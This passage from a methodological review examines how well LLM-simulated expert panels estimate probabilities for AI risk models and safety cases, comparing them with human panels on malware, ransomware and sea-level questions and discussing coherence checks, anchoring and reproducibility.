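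A larger panel reduces the effect of one careless answer, but it doesn't make the answers easier to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their average estimates gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Nobody can check these probabilities before 2030, and even then there will be only one outcome for each risk.

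### Two panels in one workshop

Murray and colleagues' 2025 malware workshop shows how far two human panels can differ on the same questions. The organisers divided the participants into two groups, separating people from the same organisation, and gave everyone the same documents. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would create malware using a model that could solve that task but none harder. The baseline chance without a model was 25%.

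The averages below come from the experts' published final answers. The times are those of the fastest human team to solve each task.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Time | Panel A | Panel B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
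| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

The panels agreed about a weak model but disagreed about a strong one. Panel A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the harder tasks would help them a lot. Panel B argued that each task is an isolated puzzle, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Both arguments are sensible. A higher benchmark score wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the panels disagreed about what the score means outside the benchmark.

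Discussion reduced disagreement within each panel but not between the panels. On the fourth task, one member of panel A moved from 40% to 55%, close to the 60% of the other two, and the gap between the panels grew from 18 to 25 points. On the fifth task, both remaining members of panel B finished at 38%, while three other experts who had read the same documents answered 70% or more. An organiser who had run only panel B would have seen complete agreement and no sign of the higher estimates.

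The panels were very small. Two experts left halfway through, so panel A had three members and panel B had two for the last three tasks. If one of panel B's members had been on panel A and still answered 38% on the last task, panel A's average would have been 63% instead of 72%.

In their report on AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues note that some of their workshop participants worried that nobody had validated LLM-simulated experts. But they add that the human baseline is uncertain too, because groups of human experts diverge.

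### The malware tasks repeated with language models

Lorenz and Fritz put the same five tasks to a panel of GPT-5.1 and a panel of Claude Opus 4.1. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from human panel A by 5.0 points, and the Opus panel differed from it by 12.8. Panel A was the less optimistic of the two human panels about security, and Opus's estimates were even higher.

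GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from panel A, closer than panel B, which was 16.6 points away. Lorenz and Fritz don't report the distance between GPT-5.1 and panel B, but it must be at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0). The study doesn't show that panel A is a better standard than panel B.

As a baseline, someone who ignored the tasks and repeated the starting figure of 25% every time would be 22.8 points from panel A on average, much further away than either LLM panel. They would be only 6.1 points from panel B, about half the smallest possible distance for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 therefore made good use of the evidence if panel A is right, but would have done better to ignore it if panel B is right.

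Both LLM panels departed most from the humans on the third task, Unbreakable. Their estimates were between 51% and 61%, while the human panels gave 39% and 30%. This task accounts for at least 12 of the 25 points by which GPT-5.1 and panel A differed over all five tasks. The experts noticed that Unbreakable takes a long time without being especially hard. One member of panel A called it tedious, said it needed less creativity than the previous task, and lowered their estimate accordingly. The models may have relied on the solving time, which was printed in the documents. If so, a safety-case panel might make a similar mistake with a long and expensive evaluation that didn't test much.

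### Nine experts and five personas

The SaferAI study compared people and models on a larger set of questions. The five Claude Sonnet 4.5 personas and the nine experts recruited by Murray and colleagues estimated the same inputs to a risk model for ransomware attacks on small businesses.

The LLM panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. The study leaves unclear whether the 6% is in percentage points or is a fraction of the human estimate. If the experts estimated 40%, the difference could be 6 percentage points or 2.4.

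It is also unclear how hard it was to get this close. Both panels received an estimate of each probability for attackers without AI. If the experts seldom moved far from those estimates, simply repeating them might also have come within 6%. Murray and colleagues don't report that comparison, which would be easy to add to future studies.

The human experts also made some odd errors. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, even though the question was how much AI would help the attackers. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38.

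The LLM panel expressed uncertainty less consistently than the human experts, and in some cases its estimates fell as the assumed AI became more capable. The human experts' distributions for total risk had heavier tails at higher levels of AI capability, so they gave extreme losses more probability. This is reasonable because nobody has yet observed attackers with AI that capable. The LLM panel's distributions did not show this pattern and were narrowest for the AI systems available at the time.

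This is the only one of the study's nine risk models with human estimates for comparison. The LLM panel's figures were often lower than the experts', so Murray and colleagues warn that the panel's estimates of total risk may be systematically too low, and advise against using the numbers directly for decisions without further validation.

### How modest gaps become large ones

For the ransomware model as a whole, the human experts expected AI to increase total risk far more than the LLM panel did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. This may seem surprising when the probabilities were so close, but the model multiplies its inputs:

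total risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

If an LLM panel's estimates for two of the three quantities are 70% below the experts' and everything else is identical, the panel's total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the experts' total, or about 11 times lower. Lower probability estimates widen the gap because the attackers must succeed at every step. With six steps, estimates that are each 6% lower reduce the probability of overall success by 31% (1 − 0.94⁶).

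The study measures total risk by the mean of people's answers, which can widen the gap further because one very high answer can dominate a mean. Suppose eight experts think AI will triple the risk and a ninth thinks AI will multiply it by 100. Their median is 3, but their mean is about 14. An LLM panel in which every answer is 3 would match the median exactly, yet its mean would be almost five times lower. The human distributions did have this shape, with a mean above the middle half of the values. Some of the tenfold gap may therefore come from one or two pessimists rather than from a general difference between people and models.

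A safety case contains probabilities rather than counts of attackers, so gaps this large are unlikely, but smaller ones still matter. In the fragment about novel attacks, estimates that were all 6% too high would raise the overall figure by about 50%, from 0.17 to 0.26. If each estimate were off by about 6% in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel and the overall figure would typically be off by about 16%. A comparison with human experts should therefore report the direction of every gap as well as the average size, since a panel that slightly overstates safety on every question is more dangerous than one that makes larger mistakes in both directions.

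Krys, who co-wrote the SaferAI study, has raised a related doubt about breaking risks into small parts. Experts told the team that narrow questions were easier to think about, and consensus on them was also easier to reach. But he is not sure the benefit remains once the answers are fed through the rest of the risk model. The standard textbook on the subject cites evidence that detailed questions produce better estimates, but it dates from 1988 to 1996 and doesn't concern models of this kind.

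### The ransomware estimates with other models

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware estimates with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 in place of Sonnet 4.5. The LLM panels' probabilities again tracked the human medians well. The large differences were in the counts, apart from one in the average ransom, which most panellists had misread. The figures below are second-round medians for an AI system able to solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row is the product of the medians, a rough estimate of how many attempted attacks each panel expected.

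| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's estimates were about 30% below the humans', while Opus 4.1's were about 13 times higher than the humans'. In the original study, Sonnet 4.5 mostly underestimated quantities. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 erred in opposite directions despite coming from the same company, although their prompts also differed. These results therefore don't show that LLM panels are generally more cautious than people, and they don't justify raising the panels' estimates by a fixed factor.

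A reader could not have detected the difference from the panellists' explanations. In the second round, every panellist in both LLM panels mentioned some limit on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement or a saturated market. With these limits, the GPT-5.1 panel estimated that the number could grow to about 2.7 times the original, and the Opus 4.1 panel estimated about 18 times. Lorenz and Fritz used another language model to sort 1,862 explanations, from humans and LLM panels, by the kinds of reasoning they contained. After they accounted for the panel and the question, the kind of reasoning explained only another 1.8% of the variation in the estimates.

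A safety case is hard to check by reading the panel's explanations, because they list considerations without showing how much weight each one gets in the estimate. Two panellists could both explain that executives have a financial incentive to delay a shutdown but that the protocol limits their discretion, and then answer 30% and 85%.

### Ice sheets and sea level

To test whether the method works outside cybersecurity, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues. In the original, 22 specialists estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to global sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They considered a low-warming scenario that levels off at 2°C and a high-warming scenario that reaches 5°C. For each ice sheet, date and scenario, they gave a median and a range meant to contain the true value with 90% probability.

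Individual answers from 14 specialists were usable. Lorenz and Fritz drew random groups of five specialists from the 14 to match the size of their LLM panels, and weighted every panellist equally.

The paper reports that the LLM panels track the human medians at near-term horizons and diverge at longer ones. This description is generous for 2050, where both LLM panels had medians of about 65 mm under high warming, compared with a human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the GPT-5.1 median was still about half the human median, while the Opus 4.1 median had reached it. The two LLM medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

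The models' training data may have included the Bamber study, which appeared years before their training ended, but memory of it evidently didn't produce agreement. The data may also have included several years of later research on ice sheets, so the models could be right where they differ from the specialists. The comparison therefore can't show whether such a gap means that the LLM panel is less informed than the experts or better informed.

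Lorenz and Fritz also reran the study after adding measurements made since 2018 to the GPT-5.1 panel's instructions. The panel's medians fell by between 11% and 28%, depending on the year and scenario. For 2300 with high warming, the median fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm.

The panel evidently reacted to the measurements, but may have done so too strongly. The new data covered two to five years, in which each ice sheet had added between 0.1 and 0.2 mm more to sea level than its earlier trend implied, and the uncertainty was larger than the effect in every case. It isn't obvious why such data should lower a forecast for 2300 under 5°C of warming by 237 mm. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change is right, and describe the rerun as a demonstration that an LLM panel can take in new evidence. GPT-5.1's training data run to September 2024, and one of the two sources for the measurements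 came out in 2023, so the panel may already have known part of the "new" evidence and counted it twice. The change also moved the panel further from the human specialists, though the specialists hadn't seen the measurements.

A developer could run into the same problem when it updates a safety case. Adding a report of one more successful shutdown drill should raise the panel's estimate very little, because a drill is easy to pass. To check for overreaction, the developer could also run the panel with a report that contains no relevant information. If the estimate moves just as far, the panel is responding to the presence of a report rather than its contents.

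### Comparisons in medicine, management and farming

Researchers in other fields have compared language models with expert raters on tasks where people can at least examine what they are rating. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), panels of doctors scored diagnoses, and a jury of language models agreed with their scores more closely than a second panel of doctors did. The malware workshop had a similar result. In the diagnosis study, though, the second panel rescored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

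Some of these comparisons flatter the models for a purely statistical reason. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a language model's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, whereas pairs of experts had a correlation of only 0.158 with each other. But an average is easier to match than a person, because individual quirks cancel out in it. If r is the correlation between pairs of experts and k is their number, one more expert of the same kind would have an expected correlation with the average of

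r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r) = 0.158 × 4 / √3.37 ≈ 0.34.

The model still did better than that, so it tracked the consensus more closely than a typical expert would. But the fair comparison is with 0.34, not 0.158. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, warns about the same effect. Its two experts agreed only weakly with each other on one of the qualities they rated. The language models agreed much better with the experts' average, but according to the study this doesn't mean that the models outperformed the experts.

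Correlation also ignores a constant difference between two sets of ratings. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) had crop scientists and a panel of language models rate successive versions of advice to rice farmers. On a seven-point scale, the models' ratings were 1.4 to 2.3 points higher on every criterion, but the models ranked the versions in much the same order as the scientists did. An LLM panel with this fault could rank the claims in a safety case but not judge whether the case meets a threshold.

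The models in that study also differed greatly. The researchers checked whether each one could identify the version that the scientists liked best, to within one version. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so on seven of eight measures, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on one. One case isn't enough to show that writing the advice caused the low score, but a developer should be cautious about using a model to assess its own safety case.

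Other studies measure agreement within the panel rather than agreement with experts. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi studies?* repeated a Delphi study about the future of AI in pathology with Llama 3 and two versions of ChatGPT. Every model, at every temperature setting, reached consensus on more of the 180 questions than the human experts had. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* describes earlier experiments in which panels that included language models agreed faster. Panel B in the malware workshop also agreed quickly, and its estimate may have been off by 30 points.

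### What a match can prove

Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with experts as supporting evidence, and not as a test that an LLM panel must pass, since the experts may be wrong. It is easy to see why if we write each estimate as a sum:

human estimate = true value + shared error + humans' own error

LLM estimate = true value + shared error + models' own error

Subtracting one panel's estimate from the other's cancels out the true value and the error the panels share. A small difference shows that the errors specific to each panel are similar, and most likely small. It doesn't measure the shared error, which could be 2 points or 40.

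Human and model panels can share an error in several ways. In the malware study, people and models both started from 25%, a figure that professional forecasters had estimated for another project. If it should have been 10%, both panels' estimates were probably too high. Both also depend on public information about cybercrime. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often conceal attacks to protect their reputation. An expert who has read the resulting reports for ten years and a model trained on them may both overestimate how often attacks succeed.

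A model sharing sources with the experts is different from it having read their answers. Lorenz and Fritz can largely rule out the latter for the two cyber studies, because both appeared after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. No choice of dates can rule out shared sources, and excluding them entirely would be undesirable, because a panel that had read nothing about ransomware could not give useful estimates.

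A match with the experts should raise our confidence in an LLM panel only modestly if an inaccurate panel would often match them too. Suppose, using invented figures, that we think there is an even chance that the panel is accurate on a certain kind of question. An accurate panel would match the experts 60% of the time, since the experts are sometimes wrong. An inaccurate one would still match them 40% of the time, because it shares their starting figures and sources. A match would then raise the probability that the panel is accurate from 50% to 60%. A better study would choose questions on which an inaccurate panel would be unlikely to match the experts, such as those whose answers lie far from the starting figure.

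Disagreement is more informative in that it sets a minimum error. If two panels answer the same question and their estimates are 34 points apart, at least one is wrong by at least 17 points. This applies to the human panels on the hardest malware task, unless they had different situations in mind. They may have, since participants asked how well defended the target was, how skilled the criminals were at using language models and how much time they had, and the organisers noticed that experts were making slightly different assumptions.

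For a safety case, the most important shared source would be the safety case itself. Human experts and an LLM panel would both learn about the developer's shutdown protocol from documents the developer had chosen. If those documents left out a time when executives overrode the protocol, both panels could still agree on a probability of about 90% for the shutdown claim.

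## Experiments on the consistency of single estimates

An assessor can find contradictions among an LLM panel's answers without knowing the outcomes or recruiting human experts. If the panel gives an 80% chance that the company shuts its AI system down within a day and a 35% chance that it fails to, at least one of these answers is wrong. Answers are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability.

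### Rules for related answers

Most of the experiments use some of these rules:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Implication | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

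The lower limit in the conjunction rule is the sum of doubts for two claims.

Suppose a panel gives the detection claim 60% and, assuming detection, the shutdown claim 80%. By the conditional rule, the probability of both is 48%. If the panel answers 65% when asked about both at once, it breaks that rule and also the conjunction rule, because two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. People also make this mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. With the illustrative values that Barrett and colleagues chose for the other components, an assessor gets 17% for the seven-day claim by multiplying the separate answers, and 24% by using the 65% answer.

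Coherent probability estimates can still be wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. These estimates obey the negation rule because they add up to 100%.

### Human-like errors in early models

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, and the other half concerned politics and society. For each pair, they asked separately about each event and about combinations of the two. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, such as

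P(icy) + P(snowy but not icy) − P(icy or snowy) = 0.

The sums of the models' answers deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with as many positive as negative terms came out near zero, while those with extra positive terms came out too high. This would be expected if every answer were pulled a little towards 50%, because the pull cancels only when the terms balance. If a model always answered 50%, the sum above would be 50% instead of zero.

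The larger models deviated less, but none was perfectly coherent. Zhu and Griffiths ran the models at temperature 0 as well as 1, so random sampling can't fully explain the incoherence.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules on eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, which the Arcadia Impact panel used. They collected questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, and generated others from news articles. A language model turned these into groups of related questions, such as a question and its negation. The eight models answered each question separately, without searching for news.

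Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor can bet against both and gain whoever wins. For a forecaster who gives a claim the probability p and its negation the probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This score is zero when p and q add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give a score of about 0.01, and the researchers count any score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

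The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed five of the checks. It also shows the correlation across forecasters between violation size and Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news questions | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
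|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question in other words | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy. The negation check is much easier to run, but its correlation with the Brier score had opposite signs on the two sets of questions. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, rewording and total probability checks.

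Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. All ten consistency checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49. Paleka and colleagues also warn that they tested few forecasters. At best, these results help a developer choose a base model for a panel, but they don't show which of the panel's estimates are wrong.

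### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-5.1, which Lorenz and Fritz used for their panels, still contradicts itself on open forecasting questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave it a search tool, 1,587 ForecastBench questions and related questions written by another model. Its probabilities for a question and its negation should sum to 1, but the average squared gap between their sum and 1 was 0.047. This corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points, though a few very large gaps can dominate such an average. The gap was about 28 points on questions from prediction markets and 13 on questions from datasets. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, it was about 47 points.

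GPT-5.1 searched separately for each question, so it may have read different news before answering a question and its negation. A safety-case panel that received the same documents every time would not have this problem. But o1-mini failed more than half of its negation checks in the 2024 study, where the forecasters couldn't search.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favourable results. Most models did very well on two simple checks, one for implication and one for mutually exclusive outcomes. The format may explain this, because a model that gives probabilities for all the outcomes of an event in one answer can adjust them to fit together.

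Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a test with more recent models in which every prompt contained the same evidence. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt states how often careful and careless sources are right, and gives each source's record. In separate calls, the model estimates the chance of closure, the chance that a certain newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careful or careless. The correct answers satisfy the total probability rule:

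0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to following the rule, with direct answers that differed from the figure implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap that would be about 9 points for a probability near 50%. All seven models were almost exact when an item was a plain calculation. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "almost always") and the claim combined several linked facts, both of which are common in safety cases.

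Potash also found that, within every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers went with larger errors. When the gap was more than about 12 points (for probabilities near 50%), the model's average error was two to five times as large as when the two answers nearly agreed. This is partly arithmetic, since two different answers to the same question can't both be right, but an assessor could still use the gaps to decide which estimates in a safety case to examine first.

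The gap between a model's direct answer and the figure implied by its estimates for the parts doesn't show which to keep. The implied figure was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Over all items, the implied figure was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Breaking a claim into parts is therefore a useful check, but there is no reason to trust the implied figure more than the direct answer.

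Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent either. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens, or pieces of text, per answer, while DeepSeek, the third most coherent, used about 16,900. A model was also no more coherent on the wordings of a question that it reasoned about for longer.

Some of the older findings need revising. Zhu and Griffiths found the same human-like bias in all four models they tested, but Potash tested seven and found small biases that pointed in different directions. On claims made up of several linked facts, Haiku tended to give the whole claim too high a probability relative to its parts, as people do in the conjunction fallacy, while Gemini gave it too low a probability. A developer therefore can't use one correction for all models. Models as recent as GPT-5.1 still contradict themselves on open forecasts, as earlier models did.

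Mixing base models is another source of contradictions. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists cases in which different models each estimated the probability of one outcome of the same event. The probabilities should have summed to 1, but the totals ranged from 0.71 to 1.34. A developer who wants several base models on a panel should have each one answer every question instead of dividing the safety case among them.

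### Removing the contradictions

Adjusting answers to obey the rules of probability is easy, but it may not make them more accurate. Suppose a panel gives a 50% chance that the company shuts its system down within one day and a 40% chance that it does so within three days. The smallest correction (measured by squared changes) sets both to 45%. If the true values are 40% and 50%, both answers improve. If they are 30% and 40%, the three-day answer was already right and the correction makes it wrong. Yuan and colleagues use a similar example about an election.

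They also measured how well several corrections worked on GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Correction | Change in contradictions | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that satisfies the rules | −100% | −2.8% |
| Asking an untrained language model to reconcile the answers | −100% | +4.0% |
| Averaging ten runs | −42% to −53% | −6.6% |
| A model trained to reconcile answers using the written reasoning | −83% to −86% | −9.3% |

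Using an untrained model to help removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. Averaging ten runs should have removed more than two-thirds of the contradictions if they had been purely random. The trained model's gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7% when it had no access to the reasoning, so most of the gain came from comparing arguments rather than numbers.

Paleka and colleagues got a similar result when they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Training on real outcomes may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such training reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although it didn't target consistency.

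A developer who corrects a panel's answers should therefore also publish the originals. In the example above, the two corrected estimates of 45% look unremarkable, but the original 50% and 40% show that the panel misjudged the probability for at least one of the deadlines.

### Wording, order and supplied numbers

The negation check also tests framing, because it compares a question about success with one about failure. A panellist might focus on reliable engineers when asked whether the company will shut its system down, and on lost revenue when asked whether it will fail to do so. But o1-mini's failures on this check don't prove that the wording caused them, since a model may also give different answers to the same question.

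Potash asked some questions in three ways, starting "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between direct and implied answers, and the wording affected their gaps by about the same amount. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Averaging would leave much of Gemini's incoherence, because its gaps were consistently above zero on some items and below it on others.

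Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to a number that the question supplies. Panels for risk models usually receive such a number, which in the malware study was the 25% chance of success without AI. Staying close to a starting figure is sensible if the figure comes from good data, so a panel that ends up near 25% may or may not be anchored. To find out, an organiser would have to change the figure and keep the rest of the evidence the same. The comparisons with human experts didn't do this, because the LLM panels had to receive the same figures as the experts.

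For the shutdown claim, a developer could give three otherwise identical panels different rough first guesses of 50%, 70% and 90%, and tell each panel that its guess was picked at random. Panels that ignored the guess would give about the same answer. If the answers differed by 20 percentage points, the organiser should leave starting figures out of the prompt unless good data support them.

The order of questions may also affect estimates, especially when panellists can see their earlier answers. An organiser could reverse the order for half the panels to measure the effect.

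### Probabilities near 0% and 100%

A safety case may need a probability of about 99.3% for each component, but most of these experiments provide little evidence about that range. Potash used only items whose true probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, and counted answers below 1% as 1% and answers above 99% as 99%. To save their experts' time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about any attack step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. Their finding that LLM estimates stay close to human ones therefore doesn't cover the steps most likely to succeed.

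Contradictions are also easy to miss near the ends of the scale. Suppose a panel gives each of the fragment's seven components 99.3%, but puts the chance that the component fails at 3%. Each pair adds up to 102.3%, which looks like a rounding error. But multiplying the seven 99.3% estimates gives 95% for the whole fragment, while the 3% failure estimates give 81% (0.97⁷).

Paleka and colleagues' check would miss the inconsistency between a 99.3% probability of success and a 3% probability of failure. Their measure is stricter near 0% and 100% than in the middle, but these answers score about 0.008, just below the threshold of 0.01. Potash measures gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The two answers then differ by about 1.1, even after 99.3% is reduced to 99%, and Potash classes a gap above 0.5 as incoherent. A simpler precaution is to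 ask for the probabilities of both success and failure, then compare the stated probability of failure with the one implied by the success estimate. Here the stated 3% is more than four times the implied 0.7%.

A slight pull towards 50% would do similar damage. Zhu and Griffiths explain their results with a model of human judgement in which a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior centred on 50%. If θ is the person's underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

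(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With illustrative values of N = 98 and β = 1, a probability of 60% barely changes, becoming 59.8%. But 99.3% becomes 98.3%, and seven such components give 89% instead of 95%. Even complete certainty becomes 99%, so the estimate for the fragment could not exceed 93%. Zhu and Griffiths found a smaller shift toward 50% in larger models, and they couldn't rule out a rival theory in which random noise causes the errors.

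Rounding has an even cruder effect. If panellists answer in steps of 5%, their two highest possible answers are 95% and 100%, which give 70% and 100% for the fragment. In steps of 1%, the two highest are 99% and 100%, which give 93% and 100%. No panellist could give the 99.3% the target requires, although the average of many panellists' answers could equal it. Neither the consistency experiments nor the panel studies report how often models give round figures. An organiser could avoid the problem by asking for the number of failures in 10,000 similar cases, though a panellist may then write 100 because it is round.

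### Lower risk from a more capable AI

The SaferAI study produced some incoherent estimates in a real risk model for ransomware. The prompt described an AI that could solve a named benchmark task and all the easier ones, so the estimated help to attackers should never fall when the named task becomes harder, but it fell for some parts of the model.

Murray and colleagues suggest that the panellists may have judged how relevant the named task was to the attack rather than the AI's overall ability. For example, a moderately hard task about breaking into web servers might seem more useful to a ransomware group than a very hard one about cryptography.

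They also suggest that the language model may have judged the difficulty of the tasks better than they did in their own ranking. This might explain the lower estimates but wouldn't justify them, because an AI that can solve tasks one to four can do everything that an AI limited to tasks one to three can, whichever task is really the hardest.

The human experts' estimates rose more steadily, but Murray and colleagues point out that the experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give rising numbers. If so, part of the difference came from how the questions were presented. Showing LLM panellists all the tasks together might make their estimates consistent too, but it could also lead them to raise each estimate by a fixed step regardless of the task.

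The same mistake in a safety case could make a more capable AI system look safer. A panel might estimate a 70% chance that a developer detects every novel attack by criminals using one model, but a 75% chance if the same criminals use a model that can do everything the first can and more. A developer who asked only about the more capable model would not see the contradiction.

Two of the nine risk models, one of espionage by a leading state and the other of ransomware attacks on large companies, produced a lower total risk with the AI systems of 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues think two causes worked together. First, the panellists wrote in their rationales that AI tools of the time would cause extra work and could mislead skilled attackers, which may well be true. Second, the panellists had received an uncertainty range for attacks without AI, and often replaced it with a much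 narrower and more symmetrical one.

A narrower range can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose that without AI an attack most likely costs $1 million, but could cost anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million. The mean is about $2.4 million. If a panellist keeps the most likely cost at $1 million but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean drops to $1 million. The estimated risk falls by more than half, although the panellist never said that AI would make a typical attack cheaper.

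For a safety claim near 100%, there is much more room below the best guess than above it, so narrowing the range tends to raise confidence. If the best guess for the shutdown claim is 95%, the same formula gives a mean of 88% for a range of 50% to 99%, and 95% for a range of 92% to 98%. An organiser could detect this fault by asking the panel to restate the original range before considering any AI, and rejecting answers that change it without a reason.

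### Repeatability without accuracy

Barrett and colleagues present reproducibility as an advantage of their LLM Delphi method over human experts, whose judgements are subjective and hard for outsiders to repeat. They ran the method ten times per defeater, and the estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 points, which supports part of this claim. But repeatability does not show that the estimates are accurate, since a program that always gave the same number would be perfectly repeatable.

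Zhu and Griffiths's experiment shows how consistent answers can mislead. When they asked a model each question five times, its answers varied most for probabilities near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. In the example with N = 98, the answers would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points at 50%, but 0.8 points at 99.3%. An assessor who reran the question would see answers clustered around 98.3%, and might not suspect that their average was one point below the model's underlying probability of 99.3%.

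Lowering the temperature makes runs agree more closely but discards information. Suppose a panellist at temperature 1 answers 70% four times out of five and 40% otherwise, for an average of 64%. At temperature 0 it always answers 70%, so the assessor never learns that the model also gives some weight to a much lower figure. Developers using newer models may not have this choice, since Potash notes that users can't control the temperature of most reasoning models.

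Rerunning a panel also requires access to the same base model, which its provider may update or withdraw. Other parts of a system can become unavailable too. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues wanted to test the forecasting system that Halawi and colleagues had published earlier that year, but couldn't run it because Google had phased out the news service it relied on.

Replacing a retired model with a newer one can change the results a great deal. When Lorenz and Fritz asked GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 the same ransomware questions, the expected number of attacks differed by a factor of about 19. If a developer's estimate for the shutdown claim fell from 90% to 75% after such a replacement, nobody could tell from the new run alone whether the company had become less reliable or the new model gives lower estimates from the same evidence. The developer could distinguish these explanations by running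 both models on the old evidence while the old model is still available.

Saved prompts, answers and exact version names let an auditor check the calculations later. To let the auditor also ask the old panel a new question, the developer needs models it can download and store, such as GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5. A stored copy could repeat its 2026 estimate in 2029, but the estimate would not account for attacks in the years between unless somebody added new evidence to the prompt.

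## Experiments on agreement and shared error within a panel

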